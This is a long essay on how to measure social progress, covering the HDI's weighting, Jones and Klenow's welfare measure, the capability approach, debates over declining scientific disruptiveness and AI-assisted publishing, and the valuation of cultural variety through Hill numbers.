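The HDI gives health, education and income equal weight, and small changes to the weights can change a country's rank. In UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025), Georgia scores 0.844 and Brunei 0.837. The two countries have similar life expectancy. Georgian adults average 12.7 years of schooling and Bruneian adults 9.3, but income per person is $20,753 in Georgia and $75,827 in Brunei. If income had a weight of 37 per cent instead of 33, with the rest divided equally between health and education, Brunei would rank above Georgia.

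The formula also implies a price for an extra year of life expectancy. In India, one more year raises the HDI about as much as an extra $950 of yearly income per person. In Georgia, the equivalent is about $2,100. These prices follow from the logarithm and the endpoints of the scales, and UNDP doesn't defend them as estimates of what a year of life is worth.

*Counting What Counts* (May 2026), a report on measures of progress by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, which the UN Secretary-General appointed, describes equal weights as easy to explain but "essentially arbitrary". The alternatives are to derive weights from statistical patterns in the data, to ask experts or the public, or to infer them from what people want for themselves. Statistical weights still involve value judgements but hide them. Experts and the public make their judgements openly, though the results depend on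 the wording of the questions and whose answers count.

None of this casts doubt on India's progress between 2015 and 2025, because life expectancy rose by about three years, mean schooling by 1.6 years and income per person by 61 per cent.

### France and the United States

Jones and Klenow's per-person measure takes its weights from estimates of what people want. Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, imagine a person who will live a whole life in one country without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, overworked or idle, or dead at thirty. They then ask what fraction of American consumption would make a life in the United States as attractive to this person as a life in France. If λ is that fraction, their simplest version is:

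log λ = [(e_F − e_US) ÷ e_US] × u_F + log(c_F ÷ c_US) + [v(l_F) − v(l_US)] + ½(σ_US² − σ_F²)

Here e is life expectancy, u the value of a year of life, c average consumption, v(l) the value of leisure and σ the spread of consumption between people. The table gives their figures for 2005.

| Measure | France | United States |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person (United States = 100) | 67 | 100 |
| Consumption per person (United States = 100) | 60 | 100 |
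| Life expectancy | 80 years | 77 years |
| Hours worked a year per person | 535 | 877 |
| Spread of consumption (σ) | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Welfare (United States = 100) | 92 | 100 |

Longer lives, more leisure and less inequality each add about 10 points to France's score. For example, French lives are 3 ÷ 77, or 3.9 per cent, longer. Adhami and colleagues' function implies that a year of life in France is worth roughly 4.4 times a year's consumption, so the longer lives are equivalent to 3.9 × 4.4 ≈ 17 per cent more consumption. This adds about 10 points to a base of 60.

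Duplicating the French population would leave France's score at 92, because the imaginary person is certain to be born and faces the same risks as before. Jones and Klenow find that welfare in the countries they studied grew by an average of 3.1 per cent a year over about 25 years, compared with 2.1 per cent for income, mainly because people lived longer.

Jones and Klenow's treatment of leisure misses Sen's distinction. It values an hour without work the same whether someone is on holiday or has spent months looking for a job. France's extra leisure includes both kinds, and total hours don't show how much there is of each. Jones and Klenow also apply one set of preferences to every country and leave out illness, pollution, public safety and political freedom, several of which are on Nussbaum's list.

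In their main version, Jones and Klenow value a year of life in the poorest countries by what people there consume, which is so little that living to 50 instead of 80 barely lowers the score. They find this result extreme themselves, and show that the loss becomes large if they value the missing years at the American level. The capability approach better explains why the loss is so serious. Someone who dies at 50 instead of 80 loses thirty years of every other capability, however poor they were.

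### Whether more options are always better

Sen and Nussbaum don't assume that more activity is good, but one can easily assume instead that more options are always good. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued against the latter assumption in *Is More Choice Better Than Less?* (1982).

Choosing takes time and information that a person may prefer to use for something else. New options also bring new responsibility. Before doctors could test for disabilities during pregnancy, nobody could blame parents for having a disabled child. Once the test exists, even parents who don't want it have to decide whether to take it, and if they decline, other people may hold them responsible for the result.

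An option can also expose the person who has it to pressure from others. A robber has reason to threaten a night cashier who can open the safe, so some shops make sure the cashier can't.

Dworkin still thought choice valuable, because it often gets people what they want and because denying people choices can be an insult to their ability to run their own lives. He rejected only the claim that a rational person always prefers more options to fewer. His argument refutes the view that progress can be measured by the number of options, but it is less effective against Nussbaum, whose list names particular opportunities and aims at a minimum level of each. It's hard to think of anyone who would be better off unable to read or see a doctor.

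A valuable new option for one person can remove an old one for someone else. When most families in a town buy cars, shops may move to the ring road, and people without cars can no longer walk to them. To call the change progress, we have to compare what different people gained and lost, which again requires deciding how much weight to give each gain and loss.

### Adaptation to deprivation

One of Sen's main reasons for not relying on satisfaction is that people get used to hardship. He often cited a 1944 survey of Singur, near Calcutta, carried out the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did. Sen thought the widows had learned to expect little and complain less, not that they were healthier.

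Researchers face the same difficulty when they compare reported happiness with income. Measuring people's real opportunities avoids part of it because, for example, doctors can find out whether a woman is anaemic even if she says she is well.

But adaptation is also a problem for the capability approach. If citizens choose the list of capabilities by public discussion, as Sen wants, people who have learned to expect little may not ask for much. If a philosopher chooses it, she has to overrule some people's views of their own lives, but she can't assume every contented person is deceived. Many people who become disabled report after a few years that their lives are going well. They may have found new things to value, in which case their adaptation is an improvement.

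A reasonable test is whether people keep their view once they know about the alternatives and can safely choose them. Nussbaum describes malnourished women without clean water in a poor district of Andhra Pradesh, India, who didn't protest about their conditions until they learned about their rights through a government programme. Their later demands are good evidence that they had not been satisfied when they were silent.

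### Two views of a space colony

*Progress toward what?*, a post on a progress studies forum, uses Sen and Nussbaum's capability approach to argue that people in the field need to say which capabilities they want progress to create. It argues that the Apollo moon landings, which many people now call a waste, looked like progress when people imagined the moon as a future suburb and feared that nuclear war would make the earth uninhabitable. It adds that some educated people in the San Francisco Bay Area see space colonies as progress, while others would prefer a liveable earth with less technology.

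The capability approach helps explain this disagreement. A colony would give people the option of living away from the earth. If nuclear war is likely, that option might save many lives, but if the earth is safe, it is worth much less to people who want to stay. So the two communities may have a factual disagreement about how dangerous the earth will be. They may also disagree about whether the colony would use money and materials that could have protected the options they value on earth.

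Even if the two communities settled both questions, one could still think that exploring other planets is among the best things a person can do, while the other would give up that chance for quiet forests and dark skies. They would share a definition of progress but weight its parts differently. If the colony took nothing away from the earth, the second community could accept it as a harmless extra. If it did, we couldn't use the capability approach to decide which community was right without ranking the capabilities.

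One commenter on the post objects that this is a job for philosophers, because people in progress studies already take industrial and scientific development to be good and want to find out what causes it. The original poster answers that people in the field still need to decide what counts as development. Thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, was new and widely used, and people still disagree about nuclear energy.

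The division of labour in the reply works better for explaining past inventions than for deciding which new ones to encourage. A historian can find out why the steam engine appeared in Britain without a theory of the good life, but anyone who recommends speeding up the next invention needs at least a rough view of what it will let people do.

### How many people there should be

Capabilities belong to people who exist. Someone who is never born isn't deprived of any options, so the capability approach gives no obvious reason to create another person, however good their life would be. It also doesn't show that an additional person has no value. A supporter of the total view could add up everyone's capabilities, and a supporter of the average view could divide that sum by the population.

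Nussbaum's minimum levels of capability rule out some population sizes. If a country can bring only 50 million people up to the minimum, a population of 60 million would leave some people below it. But if the country could bring everyone up to the minimum at either size, her list doesn't favour one over the other.

The approach is more useful for judging how a population changes. Choosing whether to have children is on Nussbaum's list, so forcing people to have fewer or more takes a capability away. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen compared China, which restricted most couples to one child from 1979, with the Indian state of Kerala, where most women could read and nobody forced them to have small families. Between 1979 and 1991, the average number of children per woman fell from 2.8 to 2.0 in China and from 3.0 to 1.8 in Kerala. Both populations were heading towards slower growth,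 but in Kerala this happened without taking away people's choice about having children.

Copying a whole population leaves its HDI unchanged, but uneven population growth can lower a world index based on averages even when people in every country live longer. Suppose two countries have equal populations, with life expectancies of 80 and 65, so the average is 72.5. If both countries gain half a year while the population of the poorer one doubles, the average falls to (80.5 + 2 × 65.5) ÷ 3 = 70.5. The index would show a decline in health, although life expectancy rose in both countries. Someone who judges progress by what each person is able to do should look at the two countries separately.

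### The United Nations beyond GDP

The global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), this was the slowest progress since the index began, apart from the pandemic years. At this pace, the world will reach the "very high" level around 2060 instead of 2030. UNDP's *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns* adds that the number of people who are poor in several ways at once, such as health and schooling, has risen for the first time since UNDP began measuring it in 2010.

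The same report introduces an index of people's relationship with nature. Countries with low and very high HDIs score almost the same on it, at 0.62 and 0.61. People in poorer countries do less damage, and richer countries protect more habitat. UNDP keeps this index separate from the HDI, so it doesn't have to decide how much weight to give nature relative to schooling.

The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP also kept its measures separate. It recommends publishing 31 indicators alongside GDP, nearly half of them from the Sustainable Development Goals that governments adopted in 2015. The indicators cover peace, human rights and the planet; present well-being; inequality; and the resources needed for future well-being. They include healthy life expectancy, children's reading and mathematics, loneliness, trust and satisfaction with life. The group wants governments to start using national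 versions by 2027 and the UN to report on every country each year from then on.

Most of these indicators are shares, rates or averages, so copying the population wouldn't change them. Total greenhouse gas emissions and the total stock of buildings and machines would both double, so the larger society would look worse on emissions and better on capital stock. The households that cook for each other would appear to improve on two indicators, since their recorded income would rise and their unpaid housework would fall. Counting those changes as two pieces of evidence for progress would be a mistake.

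The experts could not agree on a single headline figure, and they describe two possibilities without endorsing either. One is household income per person, adjusted for inequality. The other starts from the same figure and lowers it when health, the environment or some other aspect of life falls short of a benchmark. The second is closer to the capability approach, but the experts say nobody has yet estimated how much weight people would give most of these aspects.

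Governments are divided too. The United Nations (2026) received more than 160 submissions over the summer, and a summary paper in September recorded that some contributors wanted no headline figure, some wanted a few, and others wanted a single index. In November, Spain and Malaysia, which are leading the talks, published a plan for negotiating a General Assembly resolution. Without a headline figure, governments would not have to agree on weights, but they would have no agreed way to say whether a country has progressed when its people live longer but trust each other less.

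## Scientific output

Governments often cite growing numbers of research papers and patents as signs of national progress. This growth shows that people are doing more research, but more research doesn't necessarily add to what a society knows, and greater knowledge doesn't necessarily lead it to treat people better.

### Condorcet and Rousseau

Condorcet thought that knowledge and freedom advance together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he shared this view with Turgot, who believed that countries differ in scientific achievement because their institutions encourage or suppress genius, not because some have more of it. Despots therefore hold science back, and discoveries in turn help people become freer. In his *Sketch*, Condorcet gave printing much of the credit. Once a book existed in many copies, no ruler could easily destroy its ideas, and readers could check what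 priests and kings told them.

Rousseau's *Discourse on the Sciences and Arts* (1750), often called the First Discourse, argued that the revival of the sciences and arts had corrupted morals. It won a prize from the Academy of Dijon, which had asked whether the revival had purified them. Rousseau thought that learning grows out of idleness and vanity, and that it teaches people to admire talent more than virtue. He also thought it makes people less free, because refined pleasures stop them from missing their liberty. He compared learned Athens unfavourably with austere Sparta, and pointed out that China honoured its scholars but still fell to foreign conquerors.

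Sparta is an odd model of virtue, since its citizens lived off and terrorised a much larger population of serfs. But Condorcet's evidence was not much better. Science, trade and wealth had all grown together in Europe, so neither writer could tell which had changed people's morals.

### What research statistics count

The most common measure of scientific output is the number of papers. A paper may report a discovery, but it counts just as much if it repeats a known result or turns out to be wrong. A patent gives its holder the right to stop others from using an invention, and some companies collect patents mainly to protect themselves in lawsuits. Citations show that other researchers mentioned a work, sometimes to criticise it. The number of researchers measures only the effort put into science.

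Suppose a society has 1,000 researchers who publish 500 papers a year and make 20 discoveries. Adding an exact copy of the society would double the number of researchers and papers, but the new laboratories would make the same 20 discoveries as the old ones. The original researchers could also double their papers by splitting each one in two, which is tempting when employers reward long lists of publications.

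| Measure | Original society | After copying the population | After splitting each paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Papers a year | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Papers a year per researcher | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Different discoveries a year | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The number of papers would double if there were twice as many researchers and the new ones only repeated the others' work, or if the same researchers split each paper into two. Nobody would have found out anything new in either case. Dividing the number of papers by the number of researchers corrects for the repeated work but not for the split papers.

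Copying the population would raise total welfare but not the number of discoveries, because two laboratories that find the same thing have made one discovery. Real new researchers differ from existing ones, however, and may find things that nobody else would have found. This is why population matters in Jones's growth model, but extra researchers have only instrumental value there, and we need evidence of how much they contribute.

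### How much each researcher adds

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for such evidence in many industries, products and firms. They define research productivity as follows:

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity everywhere they looked. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so the productivity of research on chips has fallen to less than 6 per cent of its level then.

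This result depends on measuring growth in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the research, questions that benchmark. Doubling every two years for forty years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about a million. By the end of that period, eighteen times as many researchers were adding about a million times as many transistors a year, so research productivity, measured in transistors added per researcher, had risen roughly 58,000-fold.

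Neither figure measures how much better anyone's life became. If welfare depends on the logarithm of consumption, as in Adhami and colleagues' calculations, equal percentage gains in consumption add equal amounts of welfare, so percentages are the better guide where research raises incomes. On that assumption, the same yearly improvement in people's lives now takes far more research. The improvement has not stopped, but measuring it by the growing number of researchers would greatly overstate it.

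### Whether breakthroughs have become rarer

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, tried to distinguish research that replaces earlier work from research that builds on it. They used the CD index, which takes its name from "consolidating" and "disruptive". For any paper, let F be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only its references. Then:

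CD = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

If F is 10, B is 4 and R is 6, the score is (10 − 4) ÷ (10 + 4 + 6) = 0.3. Scores run from −1, for work that only consolidates earlier work, to 1, for work that makes its predecessors irrelevant. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because it replaced an earlier model that later researchers no longer needed. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper on calculating the structure of electrons scores −0.22, because it applied existing theorems that researchers went on citing. Both papers led to Nobel Prizes, so a paper with a low score can still be important.

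Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruptiveness score of papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. Patents showed a similar decline from 1980. In titles, verbs like "produce" and "determine" gave way to "improve" and "enhance". Yet the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed almost constant. The average fell because researchers published many more works that were less disruptive.

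A lower average is not a loss in itself, because adding papers that refine earlier work reduces it even if every breakthrough still happens. Since everyone can use a discovery, the number of breakthroughs matters more to what a society knows than their share of all papers. But if a much larger workforce makes only as many breakthroughs as before, each researcher contributes fewer, which fits Bloom and colleagues' findings.

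### The dispute over the data

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argue that the decline came mostly from faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. About 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with this score were missing from some of the 2023 study's charts because of a fault in plotting software, though they still counted towards the averages. Most works with this score had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues checked 100 such papers and 100 such patents, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did contain references. Records with missing references became less common as databases improved, so the average score fell. When works with the maximum score are excluded, the decline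 almost disappears for papers and becomes much smaller for patents.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025), the original team replies that a fifth of the critics' main sample was not research. It included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and several *Captain Underpants* books, which would not normally cite earlier work. The team also applied the critics' statistical adjustment to the original data and still found that the average disruptiveness score for papers fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They call this a large decline, about equal to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

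The remaining decline is less than a quarter of the fall the original team first reported for the physical sciences, and about a sixth of the fall for the social sciences. The comparison is rough, because the adjustment also allows for other changes in how researchers cite. It suggests that the critics are right about most of the original decline, but that some of it remains, as the original team argues.

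*Nature* published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026, under a milder title saying that data errors "can partially drive" the decline. VUB (2026), the Brussels university where Holst works, announced that almost the entire decline disappears, but added that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, note that the exchange has not settled the matter and that the critics have since replied again. Curry and Waltman blame part of the confusion on the original team's use of a commercial database it was not allowed to share.

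The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* describes an argument by Alexander Michael Petersen and colleagues that the average disruptiveness score should be expected to fall because there is a growing amount of published work to cite. On their analysis, disruptiveness may even have increased between 2005 and 2015. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) reports that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, especially in information technology.

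On the other side, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which find a decline. Some of these compare car models or Japanese woodblock prints and don't use citations, so missing references can't explain their results. But Park, Leahey and Funk helped compile the list, and the studies aren't 105 independent tests, because many apply similar indices to the same few databases.

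It is also unclear whether the index detects breakthroughs. Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, tested how often it ranks a prize-winning paper above a randomly chosen one. Guessing would be right half the time. The standard index is right 53 per cent of the time for papers linked to Nobel Prizes and 31 per cent for those linked to the Lasker Awards in medicine, while a simple citation count is right more than 96 per cent of the time for both. The test is a little unfair to the index, since prizes also go to consolidating work like Kohn's. The result also doesn't make citations a good measure of progress, because total citations rise whenever researchers publish more papers or cite more works in each.

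### Language models and untested ideas

Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, have made papers much quicker to write. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) cites a survey in which 58 per cent of researchers used AI tools in 2025, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. It warns that the pressure to publish rewards speed and volume regardless of rigour. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) found that scientists produced more manuscripts after they started using language models, and that sophisticated writing became a less reliable sign of a good paper.

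Some of the extra papers add little or nothing to knowledge. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) describes a sharp rise over three years in papers that analyse public health datasets, many of them with misleading or biologically implausible findings. Such papers are easy to produce. Someone who tests 1,000 pairs of unrelated variables at the usual 5 per cent threshold can expect about 50 apparent links by chance, and a language model can help write up each one.

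Even when good researchers produce more, knowledge may not grow at the same rate. *Using AI gives researchers a career boost* (Brown, 2026) reports on an analysis of 42 million articles, which found that scientists who use AI publish more and receive more citations, but that AI may be narrowing the range of questions they study. AI use could therefore help individual scientists' careers while leaving scientists collectively knowing less than they otherwise would.

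In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. The scientists put most of that time back into research. But nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. Many also spent substantial time checking what the AI produced.

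Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and tests eight. If AI raises these numbers to twenty and nine, the laboratory has twice as many ideas but only an eighth more results, and its backlog grows by eleven a month instead of two. The extra ideas may still be useful if the scientists can tell which are most worth testing. The problem is smaller in mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof.

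The survey relies on scientists' own estimates, and most of its authors work for Google, which sells AI. Its evidence of a bottleneck is still fairly persuasive, because Google has no obvious reason to exaggerate one. OpenAI's study of academic ChatGPT users, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), found that 98 per cent of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. That is a forecast by people who chose to use the product, so it is much weaker evidence than a count of results other scientists have confirmed.

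### Whether knowledge is good in itself

Even a tested discovery counts as progress only if it is worth having. One view is that knowledge is valuable for its own sake. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the philosopher W. D. Ross asks readers to imagine two worlds with equal virtue and pleasure, in one of which people understand far more about the laws of nature. Ross thought it obvious that the world with more understanding is better.

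Someone who thinks only pleasure is good can answer that we like the first world because understanding usually brings pleasure or useful inventions, and we forget to exclude these benefits from the comparison. This may explain some of that world's appeal. Still, many people would rather understand the universe than enjoy an equally pleasant illusion about it, and Ross's view explains this preference more simply.

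The view doesn't imply that every fact is valuable. Knowing the number of grains of sand on a beach is worth little, if anything, compared with knowing why the planets move as they do. A thousand trivial papers could therefore matter less than one good explanation, and a paper that nobody reads adds nothing to anyone's understanding.

If the value of science lies in what humanity has found out, copying the population adds none. If it lies in each person's understanding, copying the population doubles the total, but calling that an improvement assumes that more people is better. One can avoid this assumption by defining progress as people understanding more than people did before. On this definition, schools contribute as much as laboratories, because a discovery that only ten specialists understand does little for everyone else.

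Ross also ranked virtue far above knowledge. Rousseau could therefore have accepted that knowledge is good in itself and still have thought that Europe had lost too much virtue in gaining it.

### From discoveries to better lives

A separate claim is that science improves people's lives. Pinker credits it with many of the gains on his list, and the connection is clear in some cases, such as smallpox. Vaccination eradicated the disease, which killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century and has killed nobody since 1978. Someone can welcome this without valuing knowledge for its own sake or wanting a larger population.

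Discoveries do no good until people use them. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in 1747 that citrus fruit cures scurvy, but the British navy did not issue lemon juice to all its sailors until after 1795. A count of discoveries would record the improvement half a century too early. Some discoveries also do harm. The German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and farmers now use fertiliser made from it to feed billions of people. In 1915 he directed the first large attack with chlorine gas. Both came from excellent chemistry, so we can't judge from the quality of research whether it will help or hurt people.

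### Whether science makes societies morally better

Condorcet's boldest claim was that science also makes societies freer and more humane. Germany is the hardest case for this claim. Its scientists won more Nobel Prizes than those of any other country in the first three decades of the twentieth century, yet Germans still brought the Nazis to power. Some good research continued under the dictatorship. In *The Nazi War on Cancer* (1999), the historian Robert Proctor describes how German researchers linked smoking to lung cancer years before the better-known British and American studies. In the same period, German doctors helped murder more than 200,000 disabled people and psychiatric patients.

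Soviet history partly supports Turgot and Condorcet. Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and the plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov died in prison in 1943. But Soviet mathematicians and physicists were among the best in the world, and Soviet engineers launched the first satellite. Despots can ruin sciences that contradict their doctrines while generously funding those that give them weapons. China now publishes more scientific papers than any other country, yet its government censors research on much of the country's recent history.

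Democracies also build weapons. Joseph Rotblat left the American atomic bomb project in 1944, after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and some of them believed that the bomb would shorten the war. They knew the same physics as Rotblat, but none of them could work out from physics alone whether to leave.

A defender of Condorcet can reply that these cases involve science without free discussion, and that open inquiry exposes the false beliefs that much cruelty depends on. In the 1950s, most American psychiatrists considered homosexuality a mental illness. The psychologist Evelyn Hooker gave personality tests to 30 gay men and 30 straight men, and experts who saw only the results could not tell the two groups apart. Her study, published in 1957, helped persuade the American Psychiatric Association to drop the diagnosis in 1973, which removed one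 of the main excuses for mistreating gay men.

This is a good reply when cruelty rests on a mistake, but sometimes the mistake comes from scientists. In the early twentieth century, respected biologists promoted eugenics, the attempt to improve the population by controlling who has children, and American states went on to sterilise more than 60,000 people. Later research discredited much of the biology, but most of the victims had already been sterilised.

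Openness is not always enough either. From 1932, US government doctors observed several hundred Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, and left them untreated even after penicillin became available. The doctors published their results in medical journals for decades, and hardly any readers objected. The study ended in 1972 after a former government employee, Peter Buxtun, took the story to the press. The journals' readers had the facts but did not care enough about the men, and more papers on syphilis would not have changed that.

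## Cultural variety

Like a scientific discovery, a style of music counts only once, however many people play it. Many people think that having more languages, arts and ways of life in itself makes a world better. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, takes a similar position. Its member states adopted the *Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity* (2001) by acclamation, and the agency's head hoped it would one day have as much force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, according to UN News' *In a first, UNESCO adopts universal declaration on cultural diversity*.

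### Mill's experiments in living

John Stuart Mill wanted population growth to stop, but he also wanted more variety in how people live. In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859; on Utilitarianism.net as *Chapter 3 Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*), he argued that while people are imperfect there should be "different experiments of living". People differ, so a life that suits one person may make another miserable. Mill compared lives to shoes, which fit only if they are made to measure or chosen from a large stock. Trying out different ways of life also shows which ones work, so that other people can copy them.

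This makes variety useful rather than good in itself. A successful experiment can also reduce variety. If a village that bleeds its sick learns from another that keeps its wells clean, and gives up bleeding, the world has one practice fewer. Mill allowed for this, since he called diversity a good only until people became much better at recognising every side of the truth. His point about shoes would still hold then, because people would still have different needs.

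Mill cared more about variety among individuals than among peoples. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he wrote that a Breton or a Basque gained by joining French culture rather than staying behind "to sulk on his own rocks". Joining might well give a Breton more ways of life to choose from, but if every Breton did so, France would lose the Breton language.

### Kymlicka on culture and choice

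The philosopher Will Kymlicka gives a reason to protect the Breton's culture too. In *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989) and *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), he argues that freedom means choosing among options, and that people learn from their language and culture what the options are and why they matter. Becoming a priest, for example, is a serious option only for someone who understands what priests do. Kymlicka (2016) writes that individual autonomy relies on "a cultural context of choice". If he is right, liberals who value freedom should also want minorities to have secure cultures.

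Critics reply that any rich culture could provide such a context, so a minority could adopt the majority's. Kymlicka can answer that people's plans and friendships depend on the culture they grew up in, and that leaving it is too much to ask. This is a good reason not to force adults to assimilate, but a weaker reason to preserve a culture forever, because children who grow up in the majority culture will have their own context of choice.

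Kymlicka's argument supports protecting people who already have a culture, but it doesn't imply that more cultures are better. If everyone had grown up in one rich and tolerant culture, nobody would lack what he thinks freedom requires.

### Variety for its own sake

Some people think that cultural variety has final value, as many think the variety of species does. The governments that signed the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognized "the intrinsic value of biological diversity" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supplement to Environmental Ethics*). UNESCO's members compared the two kinds of diversity in 2001, calling cultural diversity "as necessary for humankind as biodiversity is for nature". But they justified this by its effects, describing cultural diversity as a source of exchange, innovation and creativity.

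In *Cultural diversity and biodiversity*, Heyd (2010) doubts that variety can be valuable in itself. To count kinds of things, we first have to decide which differences matter. If one supermarket sells more kinds of soup and another sells more brands of fewer kinds, neither has more variety until we say what we want variety for. Heyd adds that a measure of variety can't settle the disagreement over whether European settlement of the Americas was a change for the better.

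Heyd is right that counting varieties requires a prior judgement, but so does measuring welfare or health. Someone who cares about music can decide which differences between styles matter and then value having many styles. It is harder to say whether this variety is worth anything apart from the pleasure people take in it.

Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, tries to isolate that question with a thought experiment. A society sends out ships to become permanent colonies around distant stars, each founded by a million people grown from frozen embryos. It can build many ships if all the colonies start with genetically identical populations, or fewer if each starts with a different one. The identical colonies will stay extremely similar, but their people don't mind, and total welfare is higher because there are more colonies. Livermore still thinks the different colonies have something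 in their favour, because their people will have a greater variety of experiences.

Suppose we can have either 200 identical colonies or 100 different ones, and that everyone would live equally well. Someone with the total view prefers the 200, and someone with the average view is indifferent. Someone who cares enough about variety prefers the 100, even though half as many people would live.

The example has some force, but our reaction may come from imagining ourselves as visitors who would be bored by the tenth identical colony, though nobody in the story tours the colonies. Livermore compares variety to equality, which is also a feature of a whole population and not something any single person experiences. Valuing variety of experience also faces the difficulty that a new kind of misery would add to it. A defender could count only experiences worth having, but then which variety is good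 would depend on welfare.

Livermore also points out that valuing variety, in the sense of more kinds of life, resembles valuing more lives. Someone who rejects the total view can still value variety, but can't justify doing so by claiming that only how well lives go matters.

### Hill numbers

Ecologists have a standard way to measure variety, which also works for languages or music. Suppose there are n types, and that p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are their shares of the whole. The Hill number, named after the ecologist Mark Hill, is:

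D_q = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … + pₙ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The number q determines how much rare types count. If q is 0, every type counts equally, however rare, and D₀ is simply the number of types. As the mathematician Tom Leinster notes in *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), this is the most common measure in the press and in ecology, but it ignores the balance between types. The formula doesn't work when q is exactly 1, because it would divide by zero, but as q approaches 1 the result approaches:

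D₁ = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − … − pₙ ln pₙ)

A Hill number is an "effective number" of types, which *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) explains as the number of equally common types that would give the same diversity. Suppose a country has ten languages, and 91 per cent of people speak one of them as their first language, while 1 per cent speak each of the other nine. D₀ is 10, but D₁ is about 1.6 and D₂ about 1.2. If each language had a tenth of the speakers, all three would be 10.

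D₁ has the further advantage that we can split it into variety within groups and variety between them:

overall variety = variety within groups × variety between groups

The table applies this to two arrangements of ten towns of equal size. In the first, each town plays only its own kind of music. In the second, every town plays all ten kinds equally often.

| Arrangement | Kinds within each town | Effective number of different towns | Kinds overall |
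|---|---|---|---|
| Each town has its own kind | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Every town has all ten kinds | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Each town has its own kind, and the population is copied | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The overall figure is the same in the first two arrangements, but a traveller would find the first more varied and a resident would prefer the second. Copying the population gives twenty towns, two for each kind of music. Each kind still has a tenth of the players, so none of the figures changes. Someone can therefore call an increase in variety progress without thinking that having more people is better.

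In practice, too, larger populations often don't have more cultural variety. Papua New Guinea, with roughly 10 million people, has about 840 languages, while China, with 1.4 billion, has about 300.

### Cowen on trade and culture

The second arrangement resembles what Tyler Cowen thinks trade does to culture. In *Creative Destruction* (2002), he argues that trade makes societies more alike but gives people in each one more to choose from. The American Prospect illustrates the point with foie gras in the United States and the Big Mac in France. In *The Fate of Culture*, Cowen adds that the world of 1450 was very diverse, but hardly anyone could enjoy the diversity because most people never encountered it.

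Cowen also argues that trade creates new art. The Inuit of Canada did little sculpture until an outsider introduced them to soapstone carving in 1948, and sales of their work have since helped them keep up many of their traditions. The beads in South African Ndebele art first came from what is now the Czech Republic. Local music also survived foreign competition in some countries. When Cowen wrote, domestic recordings had 96 per cent of the market in India and 73 per cent in Brazil.

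The statistician Cosma Shalizi, only partly convinced, objects in Three-Toed Sloth's *Rootless Cosmopolites of the World, Unite!* (2003) that Cowen never defines diversity, and that variety within a culture may not be comparable with variety between cultures. Hill numbers partly answer this by putting both on the same scale. On that scale, trade can increase everyone's choice while reducing the total variety in the world. If the ten towns begin with a different kind of music each and all end up playing the same six, each resident has six times as much choice, but four kinds have disappeared.

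Cowen would reply that we should also count variety over time. In a passage from the book that Cafe Hayek (2017) quotes, he argues that trade speeds up change and so brings each generation new cultural goods. If the next generation in the ten towns replaces the six kinds with six new ones, people will have had twelve kinds over the two generations, compared with ten if nothing had changed.

This works well for music, which people can invent in a few years, but badly for things that take centuries to develop. Cowen admits that some losses are tragic. Tahitians, for example, have largely given up making fine bark cloth. He doubts that Polynesian culture is as vital as it was before Europeans came, although Polynesians are much better off materially. He sees no simple answer to whether the gains are worth the losses.

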